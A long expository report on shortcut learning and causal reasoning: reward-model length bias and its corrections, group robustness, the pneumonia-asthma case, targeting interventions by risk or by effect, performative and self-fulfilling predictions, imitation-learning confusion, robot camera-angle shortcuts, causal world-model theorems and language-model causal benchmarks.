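Reward models have long favoured longer answers. Fein and colleagues measured this bias with school mathematics problems. They took correct answers averaging 171 words, had a language model expand them to about 477 words, and compared both versions with wrong answers. A reward model without length bias should score the correct answer above the wrong one equally often in both cases. The oldest of the five reward models favoured the long versions. Several newer ones, whose developers had tried to remove length bias, were biased towards short answers and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one.

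Making scores independent of length is the wrong goal because longer answers are sometimes better. Suppose an answer's length is the sum of useful detail and padding, which vary independently and by the same amount, and that quality depends only on detail. A perfect reward would equal the amount of detail, and it would correlate with length. The best linear prediction of detail from length is half the length, so removing that part leaves

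detail − ½ (detail + padding) = ½ detail − ½ padding

The new reward is uncorrelated with length, but its correlation with quality has fallen from 1 to 0.71. Length is only a proxy for quality here, and correcting for it removes some of the detail along with the padding.

Fein and colleagues therefore aim to remove the effect of length among answers that are equally correct. They subtract the average internal activations for concise correct answers from those for long ones, which gives a direction p that represents verbosity. They scale p to length 1 and remove it from the activations h for each new answer:

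h′ = h − (p · h) p

The technique narrowed the gap between long and short answers in the mathematics test, and average accuracy on the general benchmark RewardBench2 fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%. It failed for agreement with users, because it couldn't reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with right ones or causing other problems. The length test also requires checking whether answers are correct, which is much harder for an essay than for a mathematics problem.

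### Separating causal from non-causal factors

Yang, Yang and colleagues offer a method that doesn't require developers to name the bias. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) presents their reward model, CausalRM, which works as follows:

1. A language model turns the prompt and answer into a list of numbers, h.
2. An encoder splits h into a "causal" part and a "non-causal" part.
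3. The reward model computes the score from the causal part alone, and a penalty limits how much information that part can hold.
4. A second predictor tries to infer people's preferences from the non-causal part, while training pushes the encoder to make this impossible.
5. A decoder reconstructs h from both parts, which discourages the encoder from discarding information.

CausalRM chose the better answer 85.6% of the time on mathematics datasets unlike its training data, compared with 83.0% for a standard reward model. On new dialogue datasets, CausalRM scored 62.3% and the standard model scored 59.7%.

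Yang and colleagues also created an artificial shortcut by adding the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of preferred answers and 20% of rejected ones in the training data. In tests where the phrase was equally common in preferred and rejected answers, the standard model's accuracy was 11.4 points lower than without the shortcut, while CausalRM's was 1.7 points lower. An earlier method that limits information but doesn't split it lost 4.0 points, so the limit on information may explain much of the improvement.

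These results don't show that the method finds the causes of people's preferences. If people tend to choose longer answers in the training data, length helps predict their choices. Step 3 then favors encoding length in the causal part, and step 4 favors keeping it out of the other part. The experiment also didn't test agreement with a user's false belief, which is a much more complex cue than the added phrase.

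### When one bias replaces another

Penalising one bias can strengthen another. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small language model using one of the reward models from Fein's study, with a penalty for each word fragment in an answer. With the strongest penalty, the average answer shortened from 204 to 170 fragments, as intended. But the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy.

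A penalty on length discourages expressions of doubt, which make answers longer and to which reward models already give lower scores. This explains the rise in confidence, though some of the lost accuracy may come from answers being shorter. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, so a developer who checked only that and length would have thought the penalty had worked.

Developers usually test a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score based only on such a set can show whether the correction removed a bias, replaced it with another or went too far. This is true even if the developers know the real quality of every answer, because the outcome also depends on the language model they train with the corrected reward model.

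In one re-evaluation, a published correction reduced the average size of the correlation between length and reward from 0.32 to 0.04 across all answers. But among answers to the same prompt, the four newer reward models tended to score shorter answers higher after the correction, and in three of them the correlation was stronger than before.

Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing a corrected reward by using it to train a language model, or to choose among the model's answers, and then measuring the answers' correctness, length, confidence and agreement with users. None of the 30 published works they surveyed reported enough of this evidence to show that a correction had succeeded.

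### Unknown shortcuts, missing labels and lost accuracy

An image classifier that can no longer use one shortcut may also switch to another, as Müller and Berens note. In the COVID-19 X-rays that DeGrave and colleagues studied, for example, several cues revealed the source of an image. Group DRO has the same weakness, because it protects only the groups that someone has defined.

Group labels are often unavailable, and even methods that train without them usually need some for tuning. Kim, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-Source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, try to avoid this need by drawing random subsets of the training data, some of which may by chance contain more examples that contradict the shortcut. They fit a simple classifier to each subset, then train a final model to do well under the worst mixture of these classifiers' predictions.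 The method outperformed existing ones on datasets including Waterbirds and CelebA, but it needs unlabelled images from the setting where people will use the model.

Removing a cue can also reduce accuracy, because many shortcuts help predict the correct label. For example, an ordinary ImageNet network classifies an image by shape only 21.4% of the time when shape and texture indicate different objects. Training on images with altered textures raised this to 81.4%, but accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 76.0% to 60.3%. Training on both kinds of image kept accuracy at 74.6%, but the network classified by shape only 34.7% of the time.

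In Sagawa and colleagues' experiments on Waterbirds, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy by almost 28 points but lowered average accuracy from 97.0% to 93.5%. Whether the gain justifies the drop in average accuracy depends on where people will use the model. If new images had the same mix of birds and backgrounds as the training data, ordinary training would make fewer mistakes overall, though many more on waterbirds photographed on land.

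## Predicting an outcome and choosing an intervention

A model can predict accurately for every group and still lead to a bad decision, because the right decision depends on what would happen under each available action. A well-known example is a model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk.

### The pneumonia model and asthma

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s project that tested whether machine learning could predict pneumonia patients' probability of death, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat low-risk ones as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. But a less accurate system produced rules that people could read, and one of them was that patients with asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia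 than other patients.

The rule matched the data. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with a history of asthma straight to intensive care, and that care was so effective that these patients died less often than pneumonia patients in general. Caruana (2017) adds in *Transparent ML* that people with asthma often seek care sooner.

The rule correctly predicted how likely patients with asthma were to die given the care they usually received. But a hospital deciding whether to admit a patient needs to know how likely the patient is to die if sent home. Asthma patients are at much higher risk without hospital care, so a hospital that followed the model would have withdrawn the treatment that made their risk look low.

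The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They could have corrected it, for example by retraining the networks without asthma patients, but they couldn't tell what other patterns like it the networks had learned. If pregnant women also received aggressive treatment, a network might recommend against admitting them. The researchers therefore chose logistic regression, which also predicted lower risk for patients with asthma but could be fixed by changing a single weight.

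Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a more flexible model on the records of 14,199 pneumonia patients. The model graphs the contribution of each feature, or pair of features, separately. It was slightly more accurate than logistic regression and learned the asthma pattern again. It also rated patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain as lower-risk, and the researchers suspect that these patients too received earlier or more aggressive care. An expert can delete or redraw a graph, but must know the correct risk from another source.

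### Baseline risk and treatment effects

Write Y(1) for the outcome a person would have with an intervention and Y(0) for the outcome they would have without it. These are the person's outcomes under do(treatment = 1) and do(treatment = 0). The baseline risk of people with features x is their average outcome without the intervention:

E[Y(0) | X = x]

The conditional average treatment effect (CATE) is the average difference the intervention makes to them:

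τ(x) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x]

If Y is a bad outcome such as death, a negative effect is a benefit. A model trained on ordinary hospital records estimates E[Y | X = x], the risk under whatever care those patients received, rather than either of the two quantities above. The following invented death rates show how much the three can differ.

| Patients | Risk in the records | Baseline risk (sent home) | Risk if admitted | Reduction from admission |
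|---|---|---|---|---|
| With asthma, all admitted | 5% | 25% | 5% | 20 points |
| Without asthma, half admitted at random | 11% | 12% | 10% | 2 points |

Asthma patients have the lower risk in the records, but also the higher baseline risk and by far the larger benefit from admission.

Estimating an intervention's effect from records has the same two requirements as the adjustment formula. The recorded features must be enough to adjust for confounding, and among people with the same features, some must receive the intervention and others must not. In the table, no asthma patient went home, so no method could recover the 25% figure from the records. A trial that sent some of these patients home would be unethical.

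A randomised trial meets both requirements. One common way to estimate effects from a trial is the doubly robust method, which starts with a model μ that predicts the outcome with and without treatment. The method then corrects the prediction for the treatment that the person actually received. For a treated person with outcome Y, who had a probability π of receiving treatment, the estimate of the outcome with treatment is

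μ(x, 1) + (Y − μ(x, 1)) / π

Suppose a trial puts half the pupils in small classes. The model predicts that one pupil will score 60 in a small class and 55 in a regular one. The pupil is in a small class and scores 64, which is 4 points above the prediction. Dividing this error by 0.5, the probability of being in a small class, makes the pupil also represent a similar one in a regular class. The estimated score in a small class is therefore 60 + 4/0.5 = 68, and the estimated effect is 68 − 55 = 13 points. A single estimate like this is very noisy, but the average over many pupils is correct if either the outcome model or the treatment probabilities are correct. A second model can then learn to predict these estimates from the pupils' features.

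### A hundred tutoring places

Suppose a school district has 100 tutoring places and two groups of students, each with more than 100 members.

| Group | Dropout risk without tutoring | With tutoring | Dropouts prevented by 100 places |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 58% | 2 |
| B | 35% | 20% | 15 |

Targeting by risk gives every place to group A and prevents 2 dropouts, while targeting by effect gives every place to group B and prevents 15. The risk estimates in this example are perfect, so a more accurate risk model would not help. Students in group A might, for example, be leaving school to earn money, and tutoring does little to change that.

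Targeting by risk would work if tutoring reduced everyone's risk by the same proportion. If it prevented a fifth of dropouts in each group, 100 places would prevent 12 dropouts in group A and 7 in group B. A district that targets by risk therefore assumes something about tutoring's effects, even if its model contains no information about them.

### Risk and benefit in five randomised trials

Sharma and Wilder (2025), in *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources*, tested this assumption with data from five trials. They estimated baseline risk from people who had not received the intervention and estimated effects with the doubly robust method. The last column of the table compares the two strategies when a model had to predict effects from people's recorded features.

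| Intervention | Outcome | People | Targeting by effect compared with targeting by risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small kindergarten classes | Test scores | 3,712 | Significantly better |
| Job training | Income | 722 | Better, but not significantly |
| Large grants to very poor families in India | Household spending | 796 | No clear difference |
| Acupuncture | Headache severity | 401 | No clear difference |
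| Liquorice gargle before surgery | Throat pain | 236 | No clear difference |

In most of the trials, people at higher risk seemed to benefit more on average, but in the job training trial the estimated benefit was about the same at every level of risk. The estimates were imprecise throughout, and there was very little statistically significant evidence that high-risk people benefited more. Estimated effects also varied greatly among people with the same baseline risk. Targeting by risk tended to do better than choosing people at random, but the margins of error overlapped in all five trials.

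Sharma and Wilder attribute the weak results of targeting by effect to small datasets or uninformative features. The acupuncture data, for instance, included characteristics such as age, sex, how many years a patient had suffered from headaches and whether they were migraines. These may be poor predictors of who responds to acupuncture.

To find out what better predictions could achieve, Sharma and Wilder ranked people by effect estimates that used their actual outcomes, which no one could know in advance. Targeting by effect then did significantly better in all five trials. This result probably overstates what even an excellent model could gain, because the evaluation used the same outcomes as the ranking. A pupil who happened to do well on the day of the test could both rank higher and appear to benefit more.

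Many organisations have no trial data, so Sharma and Wilder also simulated confounding by selectively deleting up to 40% of the records, for instance those of the treated people who seemed to have benefited most. With the idealised ranking, targeting by these biased estimates still produced at least as much total benefit as targeting by risk. When the estimates came from real features, however, the advantage in the class-size trial shrank as confounding increased and eventually disappeared.

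They conclude that biased data may be worth using if it allows much better predictions. The evidence for this comes mainly from the idealised ranking, which began with a large lead. Confounding can also be worse than in their simulation. In the report's first example, doctors treated mostly severe cases, and the resulting confounding made a treatment that lowered mortality look harmful.

A government may prefer to help those who are worst off, even if the total benefit is smaller. Sharma and Wilder represented this preference by giving more weight to people at higher risk. When someone at the 75th percentile of risk counted twice as much as someone at the 25th, idealised targeting by effect still did better than targeting by risk in every trial. The person at higher risk usually had to count at least 4.5 times as much before targeting by risk did better. Under heavy confounding, smaller weights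 were enough in the trials of grants and job training.

The results with real features were less favourable to targeting by effect. In the trials of grants and the liquorice gargle, targeting by risk did at least as well as targeting by effect, even when everyone was given equal weight.

### The case for targeting by risk

Targeting by risk is often the only practical option, because analysts can estimate baseline risk from records that predate a programme, whereas estimating the programme's effects requires a trial or strong assumptions.

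Risk is also often a good guide to benefit, especially in medicine. If a drug halves everyone's risk of a heart attack, it prevents 20 heart attacks per 100 people whose risk is 40%, but only 2 per 100 people whose risk is 4%. In *Individualized treatment effect was predicted best by modeling baseline risk*, Rekkas, Rijnbeek and colleagues (2022) analysed a trial in which 30,510 heart attack patients received one of two clot-dissolving drugs. The predicted advantage of the more effective drug increased with a patient's baseline risk of death. A simple model that assumed the drug changed every patient's odds of death by the same factor was adequate.

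Even with trial data, a model may estimate treatment effects better if it lets them depend only on baseline risk. Philipona, Mainetti and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating heterogeneous treatment effects from randomised trials*, compared two methods on simulated trials in which six patient characteristics could influence the outcome. Risk modelling first combines the characteristics into a baseline risk, then estimates how the treatment's benefit varies with that risk. Effect modelling estimates separately how each characteristic changes the benefit, which is more flexible but makes it easier to mistake noise for a real difference.

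With 500 participants, risk modelling was more accurate in most scenarios and equally accurate in the rest. With 5,000, effect modelling was better in about half of the scenarios and risk modelling in about a quarter, though the differences were mostly small. Effect modelling had its clearest advantage when a characteristic changed the benefit without affecting baseline risk, which Philipona and colleagues consider rare.

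These results support using risk to predict benefit, but not assuming that benefit rises with risk. Risk modelling uses trial data to estimate how benefit varies with risk, and the estimates could show that high-risk people benefit less. In the tutoring example, someone using this method would give the places to group B.

Outside medicine, the predicted outcome is often only weakly related to how much an intervention helps. The review *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) discusses a US programme that required some unemployed people to use employment and training services, choosing those a model expected to claim benefits for longest. An evaluation found that the predicted length of a claim was generally unrelated to how much the services helped.

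The review also examines supervised release in Cook County, Illinois, where defendants wore electronic monitors while awaiting trial. Supervision seemed to reduce missed court dates slightly more among people at higher risk, but its estimated effect differed considerably between racial groups at the same risk level. A rule based on risk therefore missed some of the people whom supervision affected most.

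There is also a moral case for targeting by risk, since many people think that those in the greatest need have the strongest claim to help, even if others would benefit more. Liu and colleagues accept that this can be a good reason, but argue that officials should defend it openly on moral grounds and not present it as efficiency. In the tutoring example, a district that gives the places to group A prevents 2 dropouts instead of 15. If it cares only about preventing dropouts, it must value preventing one in group A at least 7.5 times as much as preventing one in group B. It might also believe that students at high risk are entitled to tutoring whether or not the tutoring works.

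### When predictions change the data

Performative prediction is the study of predictions that influence the outcomes they are meant to predict. Suppose that without tutoring, 36% of a group of students would drop out. Their school gives them more tutoring the higher their predicted risk, and this lowers the dropout rate by half of the prediction:

actual rate = 36% − ½ × predicted rate

A model trained on data from before the tutoring programme predicts that 36% of students will drop out, so the school provides a lot of tutoring and 18% drop out. The school retrains the model on the new data. It now predicts 18%, so the school reduces the tutoring and 27% drop out. The next prediction is 27%, so the school increases the tutoring and the rate falls to 22.5%. The cycle settles at 24%, where the prediction matches the outcome it produces.

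The prediction of 24% is accurate, but more students drop out than when the model predicted 36%. Retraining improved the model's accuracy by reducing the help students received. The school could avoid this by having the model predict baseline risk, which stays at 36% whatever the school does. The school would then have to decide separately how much tutoring to provide at that risk.

In earlier work, Juan Perdomo and others examined when repeated retraining reaches a stable point like this one. If tutoring had a stronger effect, the predictions could keep swinging back and forth.

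Changes in policy can also make a model's predictions outdated. If a court introduces services that help defendants attend their hearings, a model trained on earlier records will overestimate how many miss them. Liu and colleagues note that other researchers call such predictions "zombie predictions".

Past decisions also determine which outcomes appear in the data, which is why the data didn't show the danger of sending asthma patients home. Similarly, a court can't observe whether a defendant it kept in jail would have missed a hearing, and a bank can't observe whether an applicant it rejected would have repaid a loan. If the bank tests a model only on the applicants it approved, the results can misrepresent the model's accuracy and fairness for all applicants.

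### How a harmful model can still look accurate

van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, prove that a model can be harmful without its predictions getting worse. In their example, a medical centre gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. Because the treatment has side effects, the centre decides to reserve it for patients likely to live longest. A model predicts from a tumour's growth rate whether a patient will survive six months. Patients with fast-growing tumours have worse prospects, so the centre stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy than slow-growing ones.

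With invented survival rates and two groups of equal size, the results could look like this:

| | Before the model | After the model |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing tumours | 70% survive | 70% survive |
| Fast-growing tumours | 50% survive | 30% survive |
| All patients | 60% survive | 50% survive |
| Model's AUC | 0.60 | 0.70 |

Survival has fallen, but the model's AUC has risen because the two groups now differ more. If patients with slow-growing tumours would do equally well without radiotherapy, the centre could have withdrawn it from them instead. It would then have treated half as many patients and kept overall survival at 60%.

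The proof covers models with a single yes-or-no feature, such as whether a tumour grows quickly. It assumes that doctors previously treated either everyone or no one, that they now treat only patients whose predicted probability is above a threshold, and that the mix of patients stays the same. Under these assumptions, only one group's treatment can change. In the example, the patients with better prospects receive the same care as before, so the gap between the groups can widen only if the other patients do worse.

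A helpful model can look worse for the same reason. Suppose a clinic that has never prescribed a certain drug starts giving it to patients whom the model rates at high risk of a heart attack. If the rate of heart attacks among these patients falls from 20% to 12%, while the rate among low-risk patients stays at 5%, the two groups become harder to tell apart and the model's AUC falls. A hospital that looked only at the AUC might withdraw the model even though its use was preventing heart attacks.

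In simulations, van Amsterdam and colleagues found that harmful models could keep or increase their AUC without extreme treatment effects, and even when the treatment helped every patient by a similar amount. In some cases the AUC rose by more than 0.1.

Calibration, another common measure, does not solve the problem. A model is calibrated if, for example, 20% of the patients to whom it gives a 20% risk go on to have the outcome. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in the same setting, a model that is calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using it can't have affected outcomes. Either nobody's treatment changed, or it changed only for people on whom the treatment has no effect. A calibrated model that changes outcomes must therefore lose its calibration, whether it helps or harms patients. For example, the cancer model predicted 50% survival for patients with fast-growing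 tumours, but only 30% now survive.

Comparing patients' outcomes before and after a model is introduced is more informative, but other changes in care during the same period can distort the comparison. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a trial that gives randomly selected doctors access to the model and compares their patients' outcomes with those of other doctors' patients. They note that US and European medical regulators' guidance on monitoring AI after approval focuses mostly on predictive performance.

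### Evidence from systems in use

Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System shows that an accurate risk score may achieve little. Twice a year, schools receive a list of their students, each marked green, yellow or red for low, moderate or high risk of not graduating on time (Route Fifty, *Takeaways from our investigation into Wisconsin’s racially inequitable dropout algorithm*, 2023). *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) evaluated the system with nearly a decade of data. Liu and colleagues summarise the evidence as suggesting weak or no effects on students' success. The evaluation was observational, so it can't rule out a small benefit.

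In their evaluation, Perdomo and colleagues also questioned whether schools needed individual scores. Wisconsin's schools are highly segregated, and Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that data about whole schools or districts predict dropout just as reliably. The state could therefore direct money or training to the schools where many students drop out. Perdomo and colleagues argued that this holds even if individual predictions are very accurate and effective interventions exist.

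An advising programme at Georgia State University had better results. It monitored students for signs of risk, gave them degree plans, and had advisers contact them before problems grew. In a randomised trial, the six-year graduation rate was 7 percentage points higher for students in the programme than for those who received ordinary advising. The algorithm only identified students who might need support. As *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) explains, a human adviser then talked to the student and suggested what to do.

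The trial doesn't show how much the predictions contributed, because students in the programme received more intensive advising as well as monitoring. To isolate the algorithm's effect, researchers would have to compare two groups with the same advising, only one of which had risk alerts.

The benefit may also depend on the university. Georgia State developed the programme, and the trial tested it at 11 universities with 10,946 students who came from low-income families or had no parent with a degree. According to Arnold Ventures' *Long Term Follow Up of a Randomized Controlled Trial*, after four years the programme had no effect across the 11 universities on degree completion or on whether students stayed enrolled.

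Some systems fail at prediction itself. In tests at other hospitals, a widely used model for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, missed 67% of patients with the condition while raising alerts for 18% of all hospital patients. So many alerts can lead staff to ignore them. Liu and colleagues also describe more promising sepsis systems. Mortality fell after one of them was introduced, though that evidence comes from a before-and-after comparison.

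Predicting effects instead of risk doesn't guarantee success either. In a large pilot study of employment services, researchers gave randomly selected caseworkers a tool that recommended the programme with the best estimated effect for each jobseeker. The caseworkers largely ignored its recommendations.

New Jersey began using algorithmic risk assessments in decisions about pretrial release in 2017, and the number of people in jail awaiting trial has since fallen by 67%. But jurisdictions often adopt such tools alongside other reforms, so Liu and colleagues warn that it is hard to tell how much of a change like this the algorithm caused.

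Providing more help is an alternative to targeting it better. Perdomo has shown in theoretical work that when resources are very scarce, adding more usually does more good than allocating the existing ones better.

### When prediction is enough

Some decisions need only a prediction. A person deciding whether to carry an umbrella needs to know only the probability of rain, because they already know that the umbrella will keep them dry and that carrying it won't affect the weather. If getting wet is five times as bad as carrying an umbrella, they should take one whenever the probability of rain is above 20%.

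A prediction is generally enough to make a decision if the decision doesn't affect the predicted outcome and we know how good or bad the decision would be under each possible outcome. The first condition fails when a doctor is deciding whether to prescribe a drug, because the drug is meant to change the outcome. The doctor needs to know how the patient would fare with and without it.

Prediction can also be enough to choose whom to help when an intervention is known to work for nearly everyone who needs it. In Los Angeles County, researchers use records from public services to predict who is about to become homeless, so that the county can offer them cash. If the money almost always prevents homelessness, the people at highest risk are also those who benefit most, and the county can use a good risk model to identify them. The causal knowledge that the money works this well has to come from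 a trial or another source outside the risk model.

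## Whether language models and agents learn causal structure

Some models choose actions, such as steering a car or running an experiment, but their training data may show only what people did or wrote.

### Causal confusion in imitation learning

In imitation learning, a model learns to act by predicting what an expert did in recorded situations. In 2019, Pim de Haan, Dinesh Jayaraman and Sergey Levine showed that extra information can make such a model perform worse. In their example, one model learns to drive from a view of the road, while another is also given a view of a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. The second model can predict most of the braking from the light alone, so it may learn to brake when the light is on, regardless of the road. De Haan and colleagues called this error causal confusion, because the model uses an effect of braking as if it were the cause.

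Suppose the driver brakes ten times in 1,000 video frames, for ten frames each time, and the light lags one frame behind the pedal. A model that brakes whenever the light is on will be wrong on the first frame of each stop and the first frame after it ends, so it will make 20 errors and be 98% accurate. But when this model drives, the light is off at the start, so it never brakes and the light never comes on. More recordings of the same driver wouldn't expose the problem, because the driver would still control the light.

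De Haan and colleagues' remedy was to train a policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, that could work with any subset of its inputs switched off. They then tried different subsets in the environment, or asked an expert what to do in selected situations, and kept the subset that worked. A few such experiments could identify which inputs the policy should use when the recordings alone were not enough.

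### Robots that follow the camera angle

*When Listening Becomes Easier* (Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues, 2026) reports a related problem in vision-language-action models, which control a robot using camera images and a written instruction. In one simulation, the models learned two tasks that involved picking up a bowl from different places. Each task had its own camera angle, which was the same in every demonstration. The researchers then tested the models with the angles swapped.

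The model π0 succeeded 70% of the time with the familiar camera angles. When the angles were swapped, it never succeeded, and in 99% of attempts it went for the bowl that matched the camera angle instead of the instruction. SmolVLA, a smaller model that learned from the same demonstrations, never followed the camera angle, but it completed only 10% of the swapped tasks.

The researchers' choice of task determined the camera angle, the instruction and the movement, so the angle, unlike the brake light, was not an effect of the robot's actions. Because the angle and the instruction always agreed in training, a model could fit the demonstrations equally well by following either. Which one it followed depended on its architecture and earlier training. A version of SmolVLA with an older vision-language network followed the camera angle in 45% of attempts, and a version without SmolVLA's earlier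 training on robot actions did so in 17%, with large differences between training runs. Neither the size of the vision-language network nor its general performance predicted how a robot would behave.

Gerigk and colleagues blocked information from the image or the instruction at one layer at a time to find out where the shortcut entered. In early layers, the image pushed the planned action towards the one that matched the camera angle. In SmolVLA, later layers used the instruction to correct this.

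Task scrubbing, the proposed remedy, uses adversarial training to make the task hard to identify from the image features. It requires labels for the tasks but not for the misleading cue. With the camera angles swapped, π0's success rate rose from 0% to 48%, and the model stopped following the camera angle. On a physical robot, the success rate of a SmolVLA version that had always followed the colour of a cup and the background rose from 0% to 100%. A probe could still identify the task from the image features afterwards, so the method had changed which information the model used without removing the task information from the features.

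These results may be optimistic, since Gerigk and colleagues chose the method's strength partly by its success in the swapped tests. They also studied only two tasks at a time, and the method failed in one of three training runs for the model π0.5.

### What an agent must know to adapt

*Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent that chooses well under a large enough set of changes to its environment must have learned a causal model of that environment.

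The theorem covers a single decision. The environment is a causal graph that includes all common causes, with a probability for each value of a variable given its direct causes. The agent observes some of the variables, makes a choice and receives a payoff. Its regret is the average payoff it loses compared with the best possible policy. The main assumptions are:

- The choice doesn't affect the environment, as when a model classifies an image.
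- The best policy depends on the environment's probabilities, so no single policy is best everywhere.
- The agent has low regret after every local intervention, and after every random mixture of them. A local intervention changes a variable in a way that doesn't depend on the others, for example by setting it to a fixed value.
- The agent can adjust its policy to each intervention, as if someone had told it what had changed.

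The proof recovers the causal model from the points at which the agent's choice switches. Suppose an agent must choose between boots and shoes without seeing the lawn. Boots earn one point if the lawn is wet, and shoes earn one point if it is dry, so the agent should choose boots when the probability of a wet lawn is above 50%. Now we tell the agent that someone will turn on the sprinkler with probability p, and will otherwise dry the lawn. The probability of a wet lawn is then

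p × P(wet | do(sprinkler on))

If the agent switches from shoes to boots at p = 0.625, its choices imply that turning on the sprinkler wets the lawn with probability 0.5 / 0.625 = 0.8.

The switching point also depends on the direction of causation. If a wet lawn triggered the sprinkler, rather than the sprinkler wetting the lawn, turning on the sprinkler by hand would not make the lawn any wetter, and a good agent would switch at a different p. An agent that knew only the correlation between the two could not choose well in both cases.

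Richens and Everitt's algorithm uses many such questions about every variable that affects the payoff. If the agent always chooses optimally, the algorithm recovers the exact graph and probabilities in almost all environments. If the agent has small but nonzero regret, the errors in the recovered probabilities grow in proportion to that regret, and the recovered graph may lack weak arrows. Conversely, an approximately correct causal model is enough to choose with low regret.

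The theorem doesn't establish that any real agent meets its conditions. The agent would have to cope with interventions on every relevant variable, including those it can't observe. The changes agents face in practice may be much milder. In Nastl and Hardt's tabular tasks, models that used every feature, whether or not it was a cause, did best in new places. The theorem also doesn't cover driving and most other tasks in which actions change the environment. And "learned" means only that someone could work out the causal model from the agent's choices, not that the agent stores it in a form a researcher could find.

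### Agents that pursue many goals

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) extend the idea to agents whose actions change the environment. The agent has to achieve many goals in an environment whose rules stay the same, rather than adapt to many changes. The theorem concerns the agent's world model, meaning the probability of each next state given the current state and action.

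The proof assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, that the agent can observe the state fully, and that it can get from any state to any other. The agent must be able to pursue sequences of up to n subgoals. For each goal, its chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times that of the best possible agent. If P is the true probability of a transition, the agent's behaviour then determines an estimate of P whose error is at most

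√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The proof works by giving the agent either-or goals. Suppose pulling a lever opens a door 30% of the time. We ask the agent to pull it 100 times and make the door open either at most k times or more than k times, and to show by its first move which of the two it is aiming for. A perfect agent aims for "more than k" when k is 29 or lower and for "at most k" when k is 30 or higher, so the value of k at which it switches reveals the 30%.

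With n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the bound is about 7.5 percentage points for an event with a 50% probability and about 1.5 points for an event with a 1% probability. The second bound is larger than the probability itself, so a capable agent might not know that a rare event can happen. For any fixed failure rate below 100%, the bound shrinks towards zero as the sequences of goals get longer. In experiments, the recovered models became more accurate as an agent learned to achieve longer goals, even though the agent strongly violated the theorem's assumption about competence.

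The theorem doesn't apply to agents that pursue only immediate outcomes. Richens and colleagues prove that we can't derive useful bounds on the transition probabilities from such an agent's behaviour, even if it is perfect, because the agent only has to know which action is most likely to work, not how likely.

The 2025 theorem shows that a capable agent knows the effects of its own actions under fixed rules. The agent may still not know what would happen if someone changed the rules, for example by replacing the lever's spring. The 2024 theorem requires this second kind of knowledge.

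### "Causal parrots"

A language model may be able to recall that smoking causes cancer but unable to infer a cause from correlations or choose an experiment that would reveal one. Tests of "causal reasoning" often measure only one of these abilities.

In 2023, Emre Kıcıman and colleagues reported that a method based on GPT models correctly identified which of two variables causes the other about 97% of the time, on pairs like those in the Tübingen benchmark. This was far more accurate than methods that use the data. The language models could answer without the data by recall, an early strength, because they were given the variables' names and could draw on what people had written about them.

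In the same year, Matej Zečević and colleagues argued that language models may be "causal parrots", which repeat causal facts from their training text but cannot work out new ones. This would explain how a model trained only to predict text can answer questions about interventions without contradicting the causal hierarchy theorem, because text describes experiments and their results as well as passive observations.

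Text can also contain causal claims that the evidence doesn't support. Annenberg School for Communication's *When Causality is Overstated, AI Can Help or Make It Worse* (2026) describes a study of almost 200,000 social science articles. The study found causal language in 46% of them. When researchers asked language models to simplify findings or explain their practical implications, the models often made correlations sound even more causal. But with certain prompts, the models' summaries overstated causation less often than the original abstracts.

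Corr2Cause, a 2023 benchmark, tested causal inference without familiar facts. The model reads which unnamed variables correlate, and under what conditions, and judges whether a causal claim necessarily follows. *Causal Reasoning in Pieces* (Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar, 2025) notes that conventional language models often performed near chance when the questions were altered. It reports significantly larger gains with OpenAI's o-series and DeepSeek's R models, which reason at length before answering. The early failures are therefore poor evidence about the limits of newer models.

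### High scores on CLadder

CLadder, another 2023 benchmark, uses a program to generate short stories with a causal graph and some probabilities, each followed by a yes-or-no question about association, intervention or a counterfactual. In *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) used CLadder to generate 9,866 new questions. GPT-4 answered 71% correctly, and GPT-5.5 answered 95% correctly when allowed to reason.

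GPT-5.5 scored more than 99% on CLadder's questions about average treatment effects and 94% on one kind of counterfactual question. These scores contradict *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026), which claims that frontier models plateau well below a perfect score on the benchmark's questions about interventions and counterfactuals.

But Clarke and colleagues show that a high score on CLadder doesn't require causal reasoning. Many of the questions about treatment effects state how common an outcome is with and without a treatment, then ask whether the treatment makes it more likely. Comparing the two numbers nearly always gives the right answer, so a model that confuses observing with intervening can usually answer these questions correctly. In this report's first hospital example, the same comparison would make a life-saving treatment look harmful. A random forest, a simple classifier,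 reached 87% accuracy using features such as a question's length, its wording and a few of its numbers.

Clarke and colleagues also deleted information from the questions. Removing the background and the causal graph lowered the accuracy of five frontier models by only 0.6 to 4.2 points. Without probabilities needed to calculate the answer, the models still scored 61% to 71%, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers conclude that the models had most likely seen CLadder questions in training and learned their patterns.

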